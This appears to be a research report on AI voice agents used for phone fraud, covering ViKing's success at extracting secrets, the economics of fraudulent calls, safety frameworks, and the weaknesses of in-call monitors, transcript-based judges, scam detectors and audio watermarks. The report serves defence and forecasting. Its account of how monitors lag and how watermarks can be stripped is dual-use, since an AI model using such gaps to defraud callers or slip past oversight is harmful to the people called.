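ViKing is the best evidence that a fraudulent agent does not need to reply as fast as a human. It often took two seconds to reply and could not be interrupted, but it still got the secret from half of the participants.

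The agent did not need to pass for human either. Of the 240 participants, 197 said they had suspected an AI immediately or after a few exchanges, and 124 disclosed the secret. Only 43 did not report suspecting an AI, so at least 81 of those who disclosed the secret had reported suspecting one. Participants answered after learning the truth, so hindsight may have made them more certain, and some may have become suspicious during one of the harmless calls. But many people evidently thought they were talking to a machine and helped it anyway. This is less surprising given that real companies now use automated callers too.

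This evidence doesn't rule out that a faster ViKing would have done better. The human hacker, who presumably replied at a normal pace, did slightly better than ViKing, but also differed in voice, experience and other ways. Figueiredo and colleagues found that people who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to disclose information (a correlation of 0.195). They also asked people about the lags they noticed, but don't report whether those correlated with disclosure.

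Their data on call length offer a possible indirect route. The longer a fraudulent call lasted, the less likely it was to succeed, and by their estimate every additional second multiplied the odds of success by about 0.98. If an agent took an extra second over each of ten replies, the call would last ten seconds longer and the odds would fall by about a fifth:

e^(−0.0224 × 10) ≈ 0.80.

That calculation assumes that the length of the call caused the failures, but resistance more plausibly made the calls longer. ViKing hung up once it had the secret and kept trying for a while when somebody resisted. Successful calls averaged 92 seconds and unsuccessful ones about 127, which fits this explanation.

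Delay could also hurt a fraudster more directly, because a slow answer to "which branch are you calling from?" might sound evasive, just as a slow "sure" sounds reluctant. This would matter most when the victim starts asking questions. The effect probably also depends on the fraudster's story. People who ring what they believe is a help line, as ATHR's victims do, are used to call centres and may tolerate a pause. A caller posing as a frightened relative has to sound like a particular person, though people find long gaps less awkward with those they know well.

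Delay might matter most at the start of a call, when the person who answers is deciding whether to stay on the line. A second of silence after "hello?" is a familiar sign of an unwanted call. ViKing could not measure this effect, because its participants expected the call and wanted to be paid, and the team excluded anyone who did not complete all three calls. In real fraud, people who hang up in the first few seconds may be the largest group of those called.

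## What can the speed threshold tell a forecaster about misuse?

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), the ViKing team's first paper, explains that voice phishing succeeds more often than email phishing but scales badly, because a fraudster can email thousands of people at once but talk to only one. An agent that can keep up with a live conversation removes that limit, since one operator can run many copies at once. FT Chinese's *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, an opinion piece, puts the potential at hundreds of thousands of fraudulent calls a day from a single operator.

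Making 200,000 calls in a day is possible in theory but expensive. If the calls lasted four minutes each and were spread over ten hours, about 1,300 would be in progress at any moment. At the $0.05 a minute that OpenAI charges for GPT-Live-1, the voice model alone would cost $40,000 a day. Many calls would go unanswered or end quickly, which would lower the bill. Whether anyone would pay it depends on how much money the calls bring in.

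### What a call has to earn

On average, a fraudulent call pays when

success rate × money kept per success > cost per minute × length in minutes.

The break-even success rate is therefore

(cost per minute × length in minutes) ÷ money kept per success.

"Money kept" is what the fraudster has left after everyone who helped move the money has taken a share. The table assumes a four-minute call and $500 kept per success. The per-minute cost in the ViKing row is the 39 cents that its services cost per fraudulent call, divided by the average length of those calls, a little under two minutes.

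| Caller | Cost per minute | Four-minute call | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person earning $15 an hour | $0.25 | $1.00 | 1 in 500 |
| ViKing | about $0.21 | $0.86 | 1 in 580 |
| GPT-Live-1, voice model only | $0.05 | $0.20 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Person earning $2 an hour | $0.033 | $0.13 | 1 in 3,750 |

An agent that costs $0.05 a minute needs a fifth as many successes to break even as a caller paid $15 an hour, though charges for the phone line and the background model would narrow the gap. Cheaper calls make it worthwhile to ring people who are less likely to fall for the fraud, and to steal smaller sums. If one call in 100 succeeds, the $15 caller has to keep $100 from each victim to break even, while the agent has to keep only $20.

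The last row is the problem for the scaling argument, because much phone fraud pays its workers less than $15 an hour. Heiding, the first author of the survey of 4,100 Americans, wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models. He expected that to change in the coming years.

The comparison also depends on how much of a shift people spend talking. If a caller talks for only 20 minutes of each paid hour, each minute of conversation costs three times as much as it would if they talked for the full hour, or $0.75 for the $15 worker and $0.10 for the $2 worker. The agent's voice model then costs less than either, assuming that the operator pays only for connected minutes. Automatic diallers reduce human callers' idle time, so the cost per minute at a well-run call centre probably falls between the 20-minute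 and full-hour figures.

Evidence from the scam industry fits the idea that cheap labour slows replacement. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a security research nonprofit's investigation with the Associated Press, describes compounds in Southeast Asia that hold hundreds of thousands of scammers, many of them victims of human trafficking. It examines two sets of software used by workers in Myanmar and the Philippines, which translated chats into more than 100 languages, sent automated text replies and monitored the workers' screens. The compounds still relied on workers and used AI to get more out of them. Text chat is easier to automate than a phone call, so voice agents are unlikely to have replaced the compounds' workers.

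### How thin the margin is

Heiding and colleagues estimated hourly profits as well as a break-even rate. A human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Of the six voice systems in their study, three would lose money and three (Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs) would make between $1 and $3 an hour. They estimated that building the system would take 260 hours, or $16,120 at $62 an hour. Calling around the clock, a fraudster would need 226 days to recover that with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame.

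Those payback times are less reassuring than they look because they assume one call at a time. Recovering $16,120 in 226 days takes nonstop calling at a profit of $2.97 an hour, the top of the range. With 100 calls running at once, each earning the same profit, it would take a little over two days. A criminal who buys a finished product such as ATHR or CallFlow doesn't have to recover the cost of building one.

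The hourly profit is the weak point because it is a small difference between income and cost, and a modest error in either could turn it into a loss. Estimating income requires a success rate, and the team's own evidence on success is what people said they would do after hearing a recording. The estimate supports "about break-even" better than any particular dollar amount.

Heiding and colleagues do not rule out superhuman persuasion in future systems, but they see cheap automation as the main risk today.

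Automated phishing emails cost almost nothing per target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), AI-written emails succeeded with 53.8% of recipients, compared with 54.2% for emails by human experts and 11.5% for a control group. The AI emails were much cheaper than the experts' emails, and for a list of about 5,000 targets they were more profitable even after the cost of building the tool. The published version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026), reports a gain in profitability of up to 50 times. Calls cannot match that gain while providers charge by the minute.

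### Where the constraint moves

If conversation became nearly free, something else would limit fraudsters. Text scams have already reached that point. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten AI models played a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. The same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and all 1,200 together cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. Models playing buyers are a poor guide to how often people would pay, but the cost figure is solid. It covers only the conversations, and leaves out creating marketplace accounts, posting listings and opening real payment accounts, all of which a real fraudster would need to do.

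A phone fraudster needs numbers to call from, information about whom to call, calls that get past blocking, people willing to listen, and accounts to receive the money. The scarcest of these sets the pace. Counting only conversations and accounts,

frauds completed per day = the smaller of (conversations × success rate) and (payments the accounts can take).

Suppose a gang has ten callers who each hold 60 conversations a day and succeed in 1% of them. They find six victims a day, and their accounts can take only ten payments a day. If voice agents hold a hundred times as many conversations at the same success rate, 600 people a day are ready to pay, but the accounts still take only ten payments, so completed frauds rise by two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but a forecast that multiplied a real gang's takings by 100 would also ignore the limit on how many payments its accounts can take.

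**Moving the money.** Criminals commonly route stolen funds through mule accounts, which belong to other people who often don't know they are helping. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that gangs recruit these people through fake job offers and romance scams. Because this recruitment also relies on conversation, cheap agents could loosen this constraint as well as the first. Banks have trouble spotting the payments because the victim makes them, from the usual device and with the right password. A US Senate investigation found that the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

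C4ADS found suppliers selling temporary phone numbers, text-message verification and batches of virtual payment cards alongside the AI tools. This market makes it easy for new scammers to start, but it is also fragile. One supplier of 13 such products, 007TG, shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers, and a Telegram marketplace with strong links to the scam industry stopped trading at about the same time.

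**Blocking.** *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam and fraud calls, reviews software, about 93% accurate, that answers the phone and asks callers to identify themselves before putting them through. Voice agents probably weaken this defence because, unlike recorded messages, they can answer sensibly. Systems that look only at call records, such as who called whom and when, should hold up better, because a gang that makes a hundred times as many calls leaves a more obvious pattern.

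Warnings more than halved disclosure in the ViKing experiment. In Squire's test, among conversations in which the seller played along, the three more trusting kinds of buyer paid in 87 to 92%, while buyers who insisted on knowing the seller's identity paid in 21%. If automated calls become common, more people will presumably become wary and refuse to answer unknown numbers. That would lower the success rate for every caller, including clinics confirming appointments.

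### A step or a slope

The break-even model gives a forecaster no reason to expect that fraud by voice agents will stay low until the agents reply as fast as people, then jump. An extra second on each of ten replies adds ten seconds to a call, which costs less than a cent at $0.05 a minute. If the delay also cut the success rate by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, the average profit per call would fall from $4.80 to $3.79, assuming $500 kept per success, so the slower campaign would still be profitable.

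People also tolerate longer pauses than conversation studies suggest when they have a reason to wait. *Game of Phones* (2026) proposes using language models for *scambaiting*, which means keeping a fraudster talking to waste their time. It cites a tolerance of three to five seconds for pauses in human scambaiting calls, where the fraudsters wait because they expect money. The proposed system would take an estimated 1.5 to 6 seconds per reply, so its slowest replies would exceed that tolerance. Each call would cost 10 to 30 cents, so cheap automated conversation helps people who want to waste fraudsters' time as well as the fraudsters themselves.

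A victim who believes a thief is emptying their account also has a reason to wait. If the slope has a steep part, it is probably in the first few seconds of a call, before the person has a reason to wait.

Some frauds don't need to meet the speed threshold because the victim isn't waiting for a reply. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes attackers who leave a distressed voicemail in a relative's cloned voice, with live conversation as an option.

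If harm rises gradually with speed, it can start well before agents reach human speed and grow as they get cheaper, more accurate and faster. The date when a laboratory model first replies in 400 ms is then a poor predictor of when losses will rise.

### What to watch

Four measurements bear more directly on misuse than laboratory speed does.

| Indicator | Where it stands | What a change would suggest |
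|---|---|---|
| Wait on real phone lines | Median of 1.3 to 1.7 seconds on five platforms in August 2026 | Below about 0.7 seconds, fewer people hang up or grow suspicious because of pauses |
| Full price per minute | $0.05 for GPT-Live-1's voice model, plus other charges | Below about $0.03 in total, agents undercut even a $2-an-hour caller who never stops talking |
| Open models that can hold a call | Several exist, but they tend to interrupt or to follow instructions poorly | Fraudsters no longer depend on a provider that can cut them off |
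| Confirmed autonomous cases | Two criminal products, with no victims or losses tied to their AI callers | A count of victims would be the first direct evidence of harm |

The third indicator is further along than the table suggests, because a criminal can already build a cascade from open parts. *Small models, big threats* treats a fully automated voice-clone call, in which a language model writes the replies and an audio model speaks them, as something that can be simulated on modest hardware. CallFlow's recogniser, Whisper, is free to download.

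Prices in the criminal market would be a useful fifth indicator. If mule accounts and phone numbers became more expensive while calls became cheaper, that would suggest that conversation was no longer the scarce resource.

Total losses are a much worse guide. C4ADS cites reported US fraud losses of $5.9 billion in 2021 and $12.5 billion in 2024. Reported losses grew about 28% a year while few voice agents could hold an open-ended call, so a 2021 forecast that voice agents would double fraud losses within three years would have looked correct for the wrong reason. Reported losses may also be only a small share of the total. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, estimated that fraud in 2024 could have cost as much as $195.9 billion after allowing for underreporting, nearly 16 times the reported figure.

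Voice phishing figures don't separate human callers from AI callers. *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"* (Rowe, 2026) reports that interactive voice phishing was the way in for 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, saw in 2025, compared with 6% for email. Human callers could account for all of this surge. Victims can report the number and the voice, but they can rarely tell whether a person was choosing the words. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes one such victim, Sharon Brightwell, an American whose phone showed her daughter's number and who then heard what seemed to be her daughter's voice.

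### Forecasts and their record

Published forecasts about AI and phishing are mostly too vague to score. The 2024 email paper predicted that AI spear phishing (phishing tailored to its target) "may quickly become the dominant mode of phishing" for attackers with some technical skill, but it gave no date and no way to measure dominance. Voice overtook email in Mandiant's 2025 cases, but that neither confirms nor refutes a claim about how attackers write their emails. The FTC's warning that AI would "turbocharge" criminal enterprises is also hard to score, because losses rose but nobody can say how much of the rise is due to AI.

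Heiding's expectation that AI callers will beat $2-an-hour workers is more useful, because price and success rate are both measurable, but it lacks a deadline. A testable forecast would name an event and a date, for example that by the end of 2027 a police force or court will attribute losses by at least 100 victims to calls in which software held the whole conversation. No such case was public in early December 2026, so a forecaster would have to start from zero confirmed cases and two confirmed products.

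### What company safety frameworks cover

Voice fraud mostly falls outside AI developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the two GPT-Live models, without delegation, for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The group decided that neither model could plausibly rate "High" in any of these areas. OpenAI did have testers try scams and manipulation during red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but it says it then worked most on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

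This gap follows from OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to move persuasion out of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which limits its tracked categories to abilities that create new risks of severe harm. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the reasoning unconvincing and pointed to the old "Critical" level for persuasion, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

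Restoring that level would not catch voice fraud, because it measures persuasive strength, and an agent with ordinary persuasive skill can do plenty of damage if it can make enough calls. The equivalent level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same limit. This exploratory level covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and its definition does not include price. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for it by measuring volunteers' attitudes before and after they talk to a model or read material without AI.

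The size of the harm is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet EU and Californian law, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as examples of severe harm. Even added together, all the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 report come to less than $1 billion. The framework's section on harmful manipulation is about influence operations and elections.

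Meta is the exception. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated on April 8, 2026 (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026), lists large-scale fraud, extortion and scams among its catastrophic outcomes. The test is whether AI lets criminals scale up scams for "significantly less cost and/or time" than they could without it. The framework's example abilities are moving money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of fake accounts, both of which remain bottlenecks after conversation becomes cheap.

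Meta's test is the right kind, but its result depends on which human caller the agent is compared with. An agent at $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, is clearly cheaper than a caller paid $15 an hour but costs more than a $2-an-hour caller who is always on the line. Meta gives no figure for "significantly", so two careful reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Should voice fraud have its own threshold?

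Each in a series of ordinary model releases can look harmless on persuasion tests while the price of a fraudulent call falls below every human wage, and most frameworks would not detect this. Companies already test for scams during red teaming, so publishing a cost per successful simulated scam would take little extra work. Squire's public text benchmark shows that such a measurement is practical.

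The case against is also strong. Meta's criteria require outcomes that are catastrophic, impossible without AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Phone fraud predates AI, and its losses build up gradually and can sometimes be recovered. Google similarly recommends lighter security for manipulation risks because the harm is slower and society can defend itself. Safeguards on one company's model would also do little if a fraudster could assemble a cascade from downloadable parts. Google's framework accounts for this by treating a model's added risk as low when comparable models are already available with few protections.

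Speed would be the worst basis for a misuse threshold, because an agent needs the same response time to book a table as to impersonate a bank. The threshold would flag every good voice product and miss a slow voice-phishing system like ViKing. A published cost per successful scam, measured the same way at each release, would be more useful to forecasters, and nobody would have to agree in advance on the cost at which phone fraud becomes a catastrophe.

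## What can automatic monitors catch during a live call?

An in-call monitor is an automatic check that runs during a conversation and can steer, interrupt or end it. It has to keep up with speech. At about 2.5 English words a second,

words heard before the check finishes = 2.5 × check time in seconds,

so a check that takes 500 ms lets one or two words out. The operator can instead hold the audio back until the check ends, but this adds 500 ms to the response gap. The agent in the earlier worked example would then reply after 1,750 ms instead of 1,250.

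Fast agents have little time for a check before they reply. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* allows 150 to 300 ms for detecting the end of the turn and transcribing it, 500 ms for the language model, and 100 to 200 ms for the first sound. With a target of one second, that leaves 0 to 250 ms for a check.

### Before the words, alongside them or after the call

In a cascade, only the start of a reply has to wait for a check. The language model writes much faster than the voice speaks, so the monitor can check the second sentence while the caller listens to the first. A ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say, which is enough time for a slow check.

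*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on text. Its guard model takes 36 ms to check a chunk of about ten tokens, and an average reply has 16 chunks. If the language model pauses during each check, the total delay is 16 × 36 = 576 ms. If it generates the next chunk during the check, the total delay is only 36 ms, at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. Ten tokens take nearly three seconds to say aloud, so on a call even a much slower guard would cause no delay after the first chunk.

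Full-duplex models such as Moshi have no such lead, because they generate each word at about the moment they speak it. An operator must either delay all of the model's speech or let the monitor run alongside it.

| When the check runs | Cost to the conversation | What the caller can still hear |
|---|---|---|
| Before speech is released | Longer silence before the reply | Whatever the check misses |
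| Alongside speech, with power to cut in | None, unless it misfires | Also the words spoken before it cuts in |
| After the call | None | Everything |

LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a check that runs before the agent speaks. The software turns off the speech model's automatic replies, checks the transcript of each caller turn, and then either speaks a warning or lets the model answer. This screens the caller's words but not the agent's reply. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends a cascade for checking the agent's words before the agent says them.

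OpenAI's toolkit for speech-to-speech agents checks the transcript of the agent's reply while the agent is talking and can block the rest, as OpenAI's *음성 에이전트 구축* explains. OpenAI spaces these checks out to limit their effect on speed, so a few more words can get through between them. Checks on the caller's speech can lag further, because the transcript of the caller's latest words may arrive after the reply has started, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*.

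GPT-Live gives developers less control. According to LiveKit, a developer's software cannot create, cancel or shorten a GPT-Live reply, because the model starts and ends its own turns. OpenAI provides a separate "sideband" connection through which a developer's server can monitor the call and enforce rules. If a monitor finds a problem, it presumably has to mute the audio or hang up.

A check after the call can cover the whole conversation, but it cannot undo anything. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that a text service that checks only complete replies must either delay them or withdraw harmful ones that users have already seen. A phone service cannot withdraw words the listener has already heard.

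A late check matters more for some kinds of harm than others. An insult hurts as soon as the caller hears it, but a request for a security code does no damage until the caller reads out the code, and six digits take about 2.4 seconds to say. A monitor that interrupts one second after the request could still protect most of the code.

### Judging an unfinished sentence

An agent that has said "for your security, please read me the" could continue with "total on your last bill" or "code we just texted you". A classifier trained on complete replies has had little training on text that breaks off mid-sentence like this.

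Some streaming classifiers look for the first point at which the text has already become harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained one to forecast where the text is heading instead. For each partial reply, they had four language models write four continuations each. A safety model scored the 16 completed replies from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average became the training target:

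target = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) ÷ 16.

If 12 of the 16 continuations asked for the security code and scored 1, and the other 4 scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An operator could act on that value before the agent said "code".

The forecaster flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% late and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of harmless replies that resembled harmful ones. When Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, it caught 95.1% on time but flagged 6.8% of the harmless replies. The classifiers they timed took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision, which is negligible on a call.

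These results probably overstate how well the method would detect fraud. The harmful sentence came first in 91% of the test replies, but a fraudulent call often opens just as a real bank's call would, and the evidence builds up over several turns.

Yu and colleagues' results show how much a classifier gains by waiting for more of a reply. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies each system had flagged by a given sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream judges every token, while SentGuard judges whole sentences. StreamSafe, the team's own test set, includes the model's written reasoning as well as its answer.

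| Test set | System | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSafe | SentGuard | 54.6 | 89.8 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| StreamSafe | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 25.7 | 36.9 | 76.2 | 90.9 |
| WildGuardTest | SentGuard | 83.5 | 88.7 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| WildGuardTest | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 33.8 | 52.8 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

SentGuard's lead comes largely from training on partial replies. It caught 83.5% of the harmful WildGuardTest replies at the first sentence, while a version trained only on complete replies caught 53.9%.

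Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. That false alarm rate is high for a phone call. In calls with 20 harmless replies, if each reply had an independent 7.41% chance of a false alarm, 79% of calls would have at least one (1 − 0.9259²⁰). The real figure should be lower because ordinary calls contain fewer borderline remarks than these test sets, but a monitor that hung up at every alarm would still be unusable. Yu and colleagues tested only text, and they note that harmful content in audio can unfold without clear sentence boundaries.

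### What the transcript leaves out

Even in a cascade, the monitor usually gets the caller's side from a speech recogniser, and small recognition errors can hide the words that matter.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, made 24,000 variants of 100 harmless synthetic dialogues by replacing one turn in each with a harmful one, at five levels of severity. Language models then scored the safety of each dialogue from 0 to 1. With a perfect transcript, a harmful turn lowered the score from the text-only model Llama by an average of at least 0.457 at every severity level. With transcripts from Whisper, the smallest average drop was about 0.28, although Whisper got just 2 to 5% of the words in the harmful turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe's explanation is that only a few words carry the harm, so losing one can remove the evidence. Speech recognisers make several times as many errors on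 real phone calls, which presumably makes the problem worse.

Giving the judge the audio as well did not reliably help. Some models became better at ranking harmful turns by severity, while others became less sensitive to harm or less consistent.

Working from a transcript also adds a delay, which *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts at 250 to 320 ms for transcribing and then classifying. If the check must finish before the agent speaks, the full delay adds to the silence before its reply.

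Other harms cannot be detected from the words. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a monitor with two parts that can run in parallel. One checks the raw audio for children's voices, public figures' voices, and noises such as gunshots or screams. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Fixed rules then combine the results, for instance by blocking sexual content in a child's voice.

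AudioGuard judged both the sound and the words correctly in 87.1% of cases on average, compared with 74.0% for Google's Gemini 3 working alone. On the AudioGuard team's own speech test, where the harm often depended on who seemed to be speaking, AudioGuard scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, long enough for the agent to say three or four more words, so it is better suited to checking speech as it plays than to screening it beforehand. Its voice recognition covers famous people, so it would probably not notice a cloned voice of the victim's daughter.

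### GPT-Live's safeguards

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-Live's safeguards check both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. If they detect possibly unsafe content, they can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases they can end the conversation. For biological or chemical harm, OpenAI may also degrade the service for repeat abusers and act against their accounts.

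This range of responses makes sense given the false alarm rates of streaming classifiers. Steering an innocent conversation does little harm, so the system can steer on weak evidence and hang up only on stronger evidence.

OpenAI tested the models on real recordings that users had agreed to share, and on synthetic speech designed to test difficult cases. It chose recordings of topics and situations that the previous voice mode had handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often GPT-Live fails in ordinary use. GPT-Live-1 mostly matched or beat its predecessor. It scored lower on avoiding emotional reliance (0.82, compared with 0.88), but the difference was not statistically significant.

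These scores measure how the model responds, not how well the monitors work. OpenAI's red teamers worked without the system-level safeguards, so their findings don't measure the monitors either. OpenAI has published no figures for how many harmful exchanges the monitors catch, how often they interrupt harmless ones or how many words the model speaks before they cut it off. The evidence therefore shows what the monitors can do when they trigger, but not how reliably they do so.

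OpenAI lists self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content as the safety areas for its synthetic tests. Fraud is not on the list, although the red teamers did try scams.

ChatGPT's monitor protects the user talking to the model, but on a fraudulent call the person at risk is a stranger on the phone, and the criminal is the customer who configures the agent. That customer has no reason to switch on a developer's optional checks, so only the checks the provider runs itself and its power to close accounts can hinder the fraud.

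### Tool calls give a check more time

When an agent needs to act, for example to issue a refund, the operator has a better opportunity to check the action. GPT-Live passes this work to a slower model in the background. According to OpenAI's delegation guide, the developer's own software then runs any custom tool and checks whether the action needs approval. The developer can also disable tool calls.

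A tool call already added about a second in the freight tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues, and an agent can cover another 500 ms with a holding phrase. Checking a tool call is also easier than judging speech, because the request is complete and exact. For example, a fixed rule can block a $300 refund on an $80 order without needing a classifier to interpret what the agent means.

OpenAI limits what GPT-Live can do without this step. The voice models have no broad access to tools of their own and cannot run code. The background model also has its own safety training. Developers can choose a background model from another company, but then this protection depends on that company's model.

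A check at the tool call can still approve a mistake if the record it uses is wrong. The freight agents that registered deals nobody had accepted were relying on logs that appeared to show acceptance.

When an agent does harm by words alone, there is no tool call to check. ViKing needed no tool to get passwords, because the participants said them on the call. Threats, false medical advice and persuading someone to make a bank transfer themselves don't need a tool either. In these cases the operator has only the monitors that judge speech.

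### Scam detectors at the other end of the line

The person receiving a fraudulent call can also use a monitor, which works whatever model the fraudster runs. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scores the raw audio without a transcript, first after 10 seconds and then every two seconds. On 320 synthetic English calls, half of them fraudulent, its F1 score was 0.865 after 10 seconds, 0.934 after 20 and 0.966 after 60. ViKing's successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average, so a warning after 20 seconds would often arrive in time.

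The synthetic test was probably too easy. A simple model given only the length of each recording picked out the fraudulent call from a random pair 86% of the time when the team combined three training runs. On a larger set of Mandarin calls, the detector classified only 71.3% of calls correctly.

Even with the better result, most alarms would be false, because most calls are honest. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, the detector missed about 3.3% of fraudulent calls and flagged 3.3% of legitimate ones. If 50 of 10,000 calls were fraudulent, it would catch 48 and also flag about 330 legitimate calls, so only one alarm in eight would be real. For this reason, Vo and colleagues advise against blocking calls automatically and recommend using the predictions to support a review instead.

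Detectors that read the words have similar trouble. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested one on 76 harmless conversations that began the way scams do, for example with a relative asking for money. The detector raised false alarms on five of them (6.6%). *One Size Fits All?* (2025) reviews earlier work on using language models to read call transcripts, and notes problems including missed scams and biased training data. It also describes the conflict between judging a call accurately and warning the victim early.

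### Does a warning help?

A correct alarm is useful only if the person acts on it. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this with 98 participants, who heard and read a script based on real Korean cases in which the caller poses as a prosecutor. One group received no warning, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third received a message at each of the script's five stages with a language model's prediction of what the caller would say next. Participants rated their suspicion at every stage, and the table shows the group averages.

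| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Warning at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller says the victim is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a recorded "investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated warnings work and that a single warning does no better than none. Their overall comparison supports this, but the averages for each stage support it less clearly. The groups differed significantly only at the last two stages, where people who had received one warning were almost as suspicious as those who had received several, and both groups were more suspicious than people who had received none. The study is stronger evidence that a warning helps at the moment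 of the request than that repeated warnings are needed.

It also measured suspicion, not behaviour. The participants knew the caller might be a fraudster, which raised their suspicion from the start, and they listened to a script instead of talking to someone who could pressure them. Kim and colleagues point out that a real fraudster can respond to an alert, for example by producing forged court documents when the phone displays a "fake prosecutor" warning. They also did not try to make their system fast.

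### Watermarks on a phone line

An audio watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in synthetic speech, too faint for people to hear but detectable by software. It can mark the sound as AI-generated or carry a longer code that identifies the model. Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to supported GPT-Live audio, both in ChatGPT and for developers, and it offers a tool that checks audio files for the mark. The EU's AI Act is pushing other companies toward watermarking too, according to *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026).

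A watermark must survive transmission to be detected during a call. *CRAW* (2026) points out that phone and internet calls routinely pass speech through codecs, noise removal and other processing. These steps discard the kind of faint detail that can carry a watermark. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* reports that recent watermarks survive various kinds of conventional signal processing but remain vulnerable to neural codecs that were not used in their training. A neural codec rebuilds the speech from a short code and can leave the watermark out, so an attacker could also use one to remove the watermark on purpose.

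Newer watermarks hold up better. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes a watermark built into how models such as Moshi choose audio tokens. After eight passes through an unfamiliar low-bitrate codec, the detector found the mark more than half the time in 12 of 14 combinations of model and codec. Eight passes is much harsher than an ordinary call, but a detector that can miss up to half of the marked clips would be a weak basis for a warning.

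A stronger watermark would not solve the problem of open voice models, because a fraudster can remove the step that adds the mark or choose a model that never had one. A call without a watermark may therefore still be AI-generated. A watermarked call may also be legitimate, since a clinic's appointment line may use the same voice as a fraudster.

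## What is left for people to review and decide?

Suppose a service carries a million calls a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are abusive. Its monitor catches 95% of the abusive calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

flags = 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 950 + 9,990 = 10,940.

Only about one flag in twelve is real. If each review takes three minutes, people need about 547 hours a day to review all the flags, which is about 68 reviewers working eight hours each without a break.

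False alarms account for nearly all of this work. The last row of the table uses the false-positive and false-negative rates of Vo and colleagues' scam detector, both 3.3%.

| Honest calls flagged (%) | Flags per day | Real flags (%) | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,949 | 48.7 | 97 |
| 1 | 10,940 | 8.7 | 547 |
| 3.3 | 33,934 | 2.8 | 1,697 |

A large company could pay 68 reviewers, but they would still be too slow to protect anyone during a call. ViKing's successful fraud calls lasted 92 seconds on average, so a three-minute review that started with the call would end about a minute and a half after the victim had given away the secret.

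Reviewers who see mostly false alarms also tend to miss the real ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Listening to calls is a different task, but reviewers who rarely hear a real case also seem likely to start assuming that each call is probably harmless.

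People can do more by making decisions before a call, after it, or about many calls at once. Each of these jobs is useful only if the person doing it has enough time, the right information and the authority to act.

### Limits and approvals

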